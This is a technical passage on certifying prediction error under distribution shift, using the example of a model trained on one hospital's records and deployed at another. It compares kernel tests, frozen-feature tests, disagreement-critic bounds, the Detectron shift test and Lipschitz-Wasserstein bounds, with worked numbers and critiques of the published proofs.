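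For halfspaces, the difficulty disappears if, before it receives B's records, the learner can request the label of any input it chooses. An expert or a simulation might supply such labels, but hospital A can't observe how an invented patient responds to treatment.

### Removing opt from the bound

The standard guarantee is opt + λ + ε, and Stavropoulos shows that the opt term is unnecessary for classification. The learner doesn't look for the classifier h with the lowest error at A. Instead, it requires that, for every f in the class,

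Pr_D′[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ Pr_D[y ≠ f(x)] + ε.

The condition allows h to disagree with f on B's patients at most about as often as f is wrong on A's. Stavropoulos calls the largest violation, before allowing for ε, the shift multiaccuracy error. Its definition doesn't involve B's outcomes. When f is the classifier that attains λ, the condition implies that h's test error is at most λ + ε.

To see where the improvement comes from, suppose A's labels are coin flips, so every classifier in the class has an error of ½. Fitting the data could return any classifier f, and if B's labels are given by −f, then f is always wrong on B. This error of 1 is consistent with the standard bound, since opt and λ are both ½. A predictor that guesses by independent coin flips disagrees with every classifier half the time, so it satisfies the new condition, and its error on B is only ½.

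Without distribution shift, the guarantee becomes 2·opt + ε instead of 3·opt + ε. The condition is stronger than this error bound, and an efficient learner that satisfies it yields an efficient ordinary learner with error opt + ε. Lower bounds for ordinary learning therefore carry over without the loss from the factor of three. Stavropoulos uses this to obtain a statistical-query lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs.

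Stavropoulos also proves that an ordinary learner combined with the kind of tester Bun and colleagues study is enough for TDS learning under the new definition. The completeness requirement is unchanged, so the learner may still reject a harmless shift.

The definitions use labels of 1 and −1 and don't cover real-valued networks. For squared error, however, the kernel algorithm already achieves the same saving. Its fit p̂ gives the closest values to A's outcomes among all kernel predictors with squared norm at most B. On A's reference patients, these possible values form a convex set, which also contains the values of p̃*, the kernel predictor that stands in for the benchmark network f*. For the closest point in a convex set,

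‖p̂ − p̃*‖_S² ≤ error_S(p̃*)² − error_S(p̂)².

The distance between p̂ and p̃* is therefore at most the error of p̃*, which is close to that of f*. The published proof uses the triangle inequality at this step, which adds the error of p̂ and produces the opt term in the bound. The sharper inequality gives a bound of λ + 4ε instead of opt + λ + 5ε.

In the example with three networks, this lowers the bound from 0.37 to 0.27, ignoring the multiples of ε. The learner can also measure the error of p̂ on A's data. If that error is 0.10, the distance is at most about √(0.12² − 0.10²) ≈ 0.07, and the bound falls to about 0.22.

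## What can be certified for trained deep networks

The bounds so far apply to the kernel predictor or polynomial that the learner fits. A hospital is more likely to use a deep network trained by gradient descent, and passing the kernel test doesn't by itself bound that network's error.

### From the certified predictor to the network in use

Let g be the trained network and f* the network that attains λ. By the triangle inequality,

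error_D′(g) ≤ error_D′(f*) + ‖g − f*‖_D′.

B's outcomes affect only the first term, which is part of λ. The second term depends on B only through its inputs, but nobody knows f*, so a certificate for g has to bound g's distance from every function that f* might be.

A hospital that has already run the kernel test can avoid this problem by comparing g with the accepted predictor h:

error_D′(g) ≤ error_D′(h) + ‖g − h‖_D′.

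Both predictors are known, so unlabelled records from B are enough to estimate the distance between them. If the bound for h is 0.37 and the two predictors differ by 0.05 in root mean square at B, g has an error of at most 0.42, apart from sampling error. This works for any network, but the bound for g is never lower than the bound for h, even if g is much more accurate. For example, if g has an error of 0.05 at B and h has an error of 0.35, they differ by at least 0.30, so the bound for g is at least 0.67.

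If g obeys the same weight limits as the class, there is a more direct route. The test that Chandrasekaran and colleagues use checks every combination of the reference features, and not only the difference between the fitted predictor and f*. Since g is also in the class, some kernel predictor is close to g on the reference patients, just as one is close to f*. The steps of the soundness proof then give, after clipping,

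error_D′(g) ≤ error_D(g) + λ + a few multiples of ε,

as long as g's developers trained it on records that the test doesn't use. One accepted test therefore certifies every such network at once. The weight limits are the obstacle. For an ordinary small CIFAR-10 network, the required polynomial degree came to about 62 million, so nobody could run the kernel test on a class that contains it.

### Freezing the features

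The test takes much less computation if only the last layer varies across the class. Let u(x) be the list of n numbers that a trained network computes in its last hidden layer. The weights that determine u are frozen, and the class consists of all predictors a·u(x) with ‖a‖² ≤ B. The kernel is then the inner product u(x)·u(z), and the test needs no polynomial approximation because the class is already linear in the features.

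Because this kernel is linear in u(x), the learner can compare the two hospitals' covariance matrices directly. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 features, so each matrix has only 131,328 distinct entries. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the network on some of A's labelled records and freeze its features.
2. On other labelled records from A, fit the last layer â by least squares, with ‖â‖² ≤ B.
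3. On fresh records from each hospital, compute the average of every product of two features. This gives the matrices Φ̂ for A and Φ̂′ for B.
4. Find ρ, the largest ratio of vᵀΦ̂′v to vᵀΦ̂v over all vectors v, and reject if it is too large.

Let a* be the last layer with the lowest sum of errors at A and B, and write λ_u for that sum. As in the sharper bound for the kernel test, the predictions of â and a* differ by at most error_D(a*) at A. At B, the difference is at most √ρ times as large. Ignoring sampling error,

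error_D′(h) ≤ error_D′(a*) + √ρ·error_D(a*),

which is at most √ρ·λ_u when ρ is at least 1.

If nothing has shifted and the 512 features behave like independent Gaussians, a standard formula from random-matrix theory gives ρ ≈ 1.33 for 50,000 records from each hospital. If λ_u is 0.27, the bound is then about 0.31. With a million records from each hospital, ρ falls to about 1.07 and the bound to 0.28. The published concentration lemma requires far more records, about 7 × 10¹⁵ with C = 1 and δ = 0.1, to estimate each matrix to within 10% in every direction.

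Several conditions from the original test still apply. The records in steps 2 and 3 must be new to the network. If the network has memorised its training outcomes, a last layer fitted to those same records will have an error near zero even if it predicts badly for other patients. Completeness requires hypercontractive features. The predictions must also be bounded, and scaling every feature vector to length 1 keeps their absolute value at or below √B.

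The most important change is in λ. In the earlier example where only B treats children, the original test can reject because its kernel uses the patient's record itself. Training a network on adults does not reward features that matter only for children, so the network's features may look much the same for both groups. The frozen-feature test can then accept even though every choice of last layer does badly on the children. The bound still holds because λ_u is large, but we can't detect this from the unlabelled records. In the extreme case where the features are the same for every patient, ρ is 1 and the test always accepts.

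### Searching for the worst critic

A related method, which bounds the error rate of a trained classifier, has been tested on frozen features with linear last layers. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, write a classifier's error rate at B as its error rate at A plus the difference between the two. Each error rate is the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the unknown true labels with a second classifier, the critic, that makes this difference as large as possible.

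The critic is a new linear layer on the trained network's frozen features, or on its logits (the scores it gives to each class). They train it to agree with the network on A's records and disagree with it on B's. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's rate of disagreement at B minus its rate at A. With n_A and n_B held-out records from the two hospitals, the bound is

error rate at B ≤ error rate on A's sample + discrepancy + √((n_A + 4n_B)·ln(1/δ)/(2·n_A·n_B)).

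Suppose the network mislabels 5% of A's patients, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of A's patients and 30% of B's. The discrepancy is 28 points. With 10,000 records from each hospital and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points, so the error rate at B is at most 36.4%.

The older discrepancy distance takes the worst case over all pairs of classifiers. Here one classifier is fixed as the network in use, which makes the bound much tighter. For real-valued predictions and squared error, the frozen-feature test finds the worst linear difference exactly by solving an eigenvalue problem. Maximizing the number of disagreements is not an eigenvalue problem, so the critic search can miss the maximum.

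The bound also requires assuming that the true labels' discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling terms. They argue for it on the grounds that the true labels aren't chosen to make a particular network fail, so some simple critic should have a larger discrepancy than the true labels.

The assumption fails in the earlier example where B's records match A's but B's outcomes are the opposite. Any critic disagrees with the network equally often at A and B, so the discrepancy is about zero and the bound is close to the 5% error rate at A, while the true error rate at B is 95%. Unlike the TDS guarantee, Rosenfeld and Garg's bound has no λ to cover this case, since they assume that the same labelling rule applies at both hospitals.

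The evidence for the assumption is therefore empirical. Rosenfeld and Garg ran tests on 11 image datasets, including satellite photographs and tissue slides from different hospitals. They trained DenseNet and ResNet networks in the ordinary way and with four methods that also use unlabelled test images. Two of these methods, DANN and CDAN, are domain-adversarial, meaning that they train the features to make training and test images indistinguishable. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, and the coverage, which is the share of cases in which the true error rate did not exceed the predicted one. With δ = 0.01, the target coverage is 99%.

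| Method | Gap, other training | Coverage, other training | Gap, adversarial | Coverage, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 6.4 | 41.7% |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |

The last row shows an earlier method that estimates accuracy from the network's own confidence. Its estimates are close on average, but most are too high. The critic is less accurate but more reliable. Part of its gap comes from small samples. Some shifts have only 68 test images, which makes the sampling term alone at least 18 points.

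Coverage of 98.9% corresponds to one failure in 90 cases. That is weak evidence for a failure rate of 1%, since one failure or none would occur about 12% of the time even at a true rate of 4%. The cases also share datasets, so they aren't independent.

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the failures with adversarial training. A critic with a large discrepancy can be used to tell the hospitals apart, by guessing "B" whenever it disagrees with the network and "A" otherwise. With equal numbers of records from each hospital, this guess is right with probability (1 + discrepancy)/2, or 64% for a discrepancy of 28 points. Adversarial training removes the features that make such guesses possible, so the critic's discrepancy is small even if the network is often wrong. The frozen-feature test has the same weakness, because adversarial training would make ρ small while λ_u could be large.

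Restricting the critic to logits lowers the bound for a similar reason. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that deep networks' features vary mainly in a few directions, often not many more than there are classes, so the logits should keep most of the information. When they used only the features' main directions, the bound became tighter but eventually invalid. The critic's learning speed gives some warning of this. Rosenfeld and Garg turn it into a score that roughly tracks the bound's tightness but doesn't prove that the bound holds.

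### Does training find the worst critic?

Gradient descent can't maximise a count of disagreements directly, so it minimises a smooth loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

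Suppose one group makes up 30% of A's patients and 50% of B's. A critic that disagrees with the network on the whole group gains 50 points at B and loses 30 at A, so the discrepancy rises by 20 points. The best critic therefore disagrees wherever inputs are more common at B. With K classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss favours disagreement only if the inputs are less than K/(2K − 2) times as common at A as at B. For ten classes, this threshold is 0.56. The group's ratio is 0.6, so a critic trained with this loss agrees with the network on the group, and the estimated discrepancy is 20 points too low. This underestimate makes the bound look tighter, but the bound may be invalid.

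Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − q) for disagreement, where q is the probability that the critic gives to the network's own label. They state that minimising this loss maximises the discrepancy for any number of classes. But the theorem seems to need a further condition, because the loss depends only on q. In the example, the loss is lowest at q = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375, however the critic divides the remaining 0.625 among the other nine labels. A critic that gives all 0.625 to one label disagrees with the network. A critic that divides it evenly gives each label about 0.07, so the network's label still has the highest probability and the critic agrees. Both critics minimise the loss, but only the first maximises the discrepancy. Counting every patient with q below ½ as a disagreement would fix this.

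The new loss does better in practice. Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and their loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. But for small δ, the bounds from both losses failed more often than δ allows.

Marchant and colleagues also altered some of the test images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error, using eight of the datasets and networks with ordinary training. When they attacked half of the images, their loss gave the largest discrepancy of the three they compared in every case. This shows only that their loss is better than the other two at finding critics with a large discrepancy. They caution that these experiments show the assumption behind the bound can fail.

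In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) aim for a less pessimistic critic. They object that, where the hospitals overlap, the critic is supposed to both agree and disagree with the network on the same kinds of patients. They train another classifier to tell A's records from B's, then give less weight to disagreement on B's records that could have come from A. Among networks without adversarial training, the average gap for logits fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, short of the 99% target.

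The tighter bound requires a second assumption, that the patients in the overlap whom the network mislabels make up no larger a share of B's patients than of A's. This can fail even if the labelling rule is the same at both hospitals. Suppose a group lies entirely in the overlap and makes up 5% of A's patients and 50% of B's. If the network mislabels 20% of this group at each hospital and nobody else, it mislabels 1% of A's patients and 10% of B's.

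Mishra and Liu also derive a version of the original bound for labelling rules that differ between hospitals. This version adds a term λ, measured here in error rates, which they set to zero for their experiments.

### A test for harmful shift

A hospital may only want to know when to stop using a network. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses disagreement to determine this, in a test called the Detectron that builds on PQ learning.

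The test trains up to five new classifiers in turn. Each is trained to predict A's training labels correctly and, as a secondary goal, to disagree with the deployed classifier on B's records. Later classifiers concentrate on the records where earlier ones still agree with it. Disagreeing on all of B's records is given less weight than getting one more of A's labels right. If the new classifiers can still disagree on many of B's records, A's data do not determine the right labels for B.

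Some disagreement is possible even without a shift, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure 100 times with fresh records from A in place of B's. They raise the alarm only if the disagreement at B exceeds 95% of these results, which sets the false-alarm rate at about 5%. A second version of the test measures how undecided the classifiers' averaged predictions are. The table shows how often this version detected real shifts in 100 trials for each sample size.

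| Dataset | 10 records | 20 records | 50 records | Best earlier method, 10 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (a new collection of CIFAR-10 images) | 35% | 56% | 92% | 33% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from several hospitals) | 97% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| UCI Heart Disease (patient records) | 45% | 88% | 100% | 15% |

Ten slides from a new hospital were almost always enough for the test to detect the shift. On patient records for heart disease, it missed more than half of the shifts with ten records but none with 50.

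In TDS learning terms, the false-alarm rate is a completeness guarantee, but the test has no soundness guarantee. If the test raises no alarm, the network's error at B could still have any value, and an alarm doesn't show how large the error is.

Ginsberg and colleagues prove that a high enough rate of disagreement implies a shift, but their theorem applies to disagreements on records that were not used to train the new classifiers. The Detectron counts disagreements on the training records themselves, because there are too few to set some aside. Its false-alarm rate is therefore based on the comparison with A's records, not on the theorem.

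The test can miss a harmful shift if the model class is too restricted to express the disagreement. Training the new classifiers for too long also weakens the test, because they eventually disagree on nearly everything, whichever hospital the records come from. Ginsberg and colleagues leave extending the test to real-valued predictions for future work.

Their loss has the same defect as Rosenfeld and Garg's, but it is more severe. For ten classes and equal weights, the loss favours disagreement only if inputs are less than 1/9 as common at A as at B. Marchant and colleagues replaced it with their own loss and repeated the heart disease test. They used all five severity levels as labels because the two losses are equivalent for two classes. The area under the curve of detections against false alarms, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten records and from 0.913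 to 0.984 with 20.

### Shifts of limited size

Another kind of certificate limits how far B's inputs may have moved. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, use the Wasserstein distance. Imagine moving A's patients in the space of records until their distribution matches B's. The distance is the smallest average length of these moves. If it is at most r, they claim that

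average loss at B ≤ average loss at A + r·L_ℓ·L_f,

where L_f is the network's Lipschitz constant and L_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the prediction. They assume covariate shift, which means that patients with the same record have the same distribution of outcomes at both hospitals.

The claim is false as stated. Suppose the outcome is 1 for patients over 80 and 0 for everyone else. Suppose also that 1% of A's patients and all of B's are over 80. A network that always predicts 0 has an average absolute error of 0.01 at A and 1 at B. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, so the claimed bound at B is 0.01 for any r. The proof bounds how much the loss changes when the network's prediction changes, but it holds the distribution of outcomes fixed as the patient's record changes. The first worked example, a linear predictor wx + b, has the same problem when w is zero.

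A correct version has to limit how quickly outcomes change too, and λ offers a way to do this. Suppose the trained network g has Lipschitz constant L and every network in the benchmark class has a Lipschitz constant of at most G. Then g − f* has a Lipschitz constant of at most L + G. Let W₂ be the Wasserstein distance based on the root mean square length of the moves. Moving the patients from A to B changes the root mean square of g − f* by at most (L + G)·W₂, so

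error_D′(g) ≤ error_D(g) + λ + (L + G)·W₂.

In the example, x is 0 for patients aged up to 80 and 1 for older patients. The benchmark f*(x) = x predicts every outcome correctly, so λ is zero and G = 1 is enough. W₂ is √0.99 ≈ 0.995, and the error of g at A is 0.1. The bound is therefore 1.095, just above the true error of 1.

This certificate covers the trained network itself and doesn't require covariate shift. Its weakness is the factor L + G, which can be large. For the two CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier, the Lipschitz bounds were 0.87 with constrained weights and 435 without. If the benchmark class has the same Lipschitz bound as the trained network, a W₂ of 0.1 adds 0.17 to the certificate's bound for the constrained network and 87 for the unconstrained one.

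Gokavarapu and colleagues suggest obtaining the Lipschitz constant L from network verification tools, which compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's output over a region. One of their lemmas divides the gap between these limits by the region's radius, but this doesn't bound the slope. On an interval of radius 1, a ReLU network can zigzag between 0 and 0.01 with a slope of 10, but the lemma would give a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.01. Bounds computed directly from the weights, such as the product of spectral norms, avoid this error.

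The hospital also has to know W₂. Gokavarapu and colleagues assume the distance is known or validly estimated, and acknowledge that the accuracy of such estimates depends on the dimension. For example, two hospitals might each have 10,000 records drawn from the same distribution of 100 independent standard Gaussian inputs. A record's nearest neighbor in the other hospital's sample is typically about 10 away, so the estimated distance is at least about 10, although the true distance is zero. A hospital usually can't get a usable upper bound on the distance from two samples alone. It needs other information, such as an engineer's knowledge that a new scanner changes each measurement by at most a fixed amount.

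### What each method certifies

In the last column, "useful" means that the bound holds without the condition but may be too large to help.

| Method | Predictor | Certified result | What unlabelled records from B can't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | Fitted kernel predictor h | Error of at most opt + λ + ε | B's outcomes are bounded; λ is small (for a useful bound) |
| Kernel test and a measured distance | Any network g | The bound for h plus ‖g − h‖_D′ | The same as for the kernel test |
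| Frozen-feature test | Linear layer on a trained network's features | Error of at most √ρ·λ_u when ρ ≥ 1, plus sampling error | λ_u is small (for a useful bound) |
| Critic bound of Rosenfeld and Garg | Trained classifier | Upper limit on the error rate | The true labels have no larger a discrepancy than the critic |
| Overlap-aware bound of Mishra and Liu | Trained classifier | Usually a lower limit on the error rate than the critic bound | The critic assumption outside the overlap; mistakes inside it are no larger a share of B's patients than of A's |
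| Detectron of Ginsberg and colleagues | Trained classifier | False-alarm rate of about 5%, with no limit on error | Nothing for the false-alarm rate |
| Lipschitz bound with λ | Network with Lipschitz constant at most L | Error of at most error_D(g) + λ + (L + G)·W₂ | λ is small (for a useful bound) |
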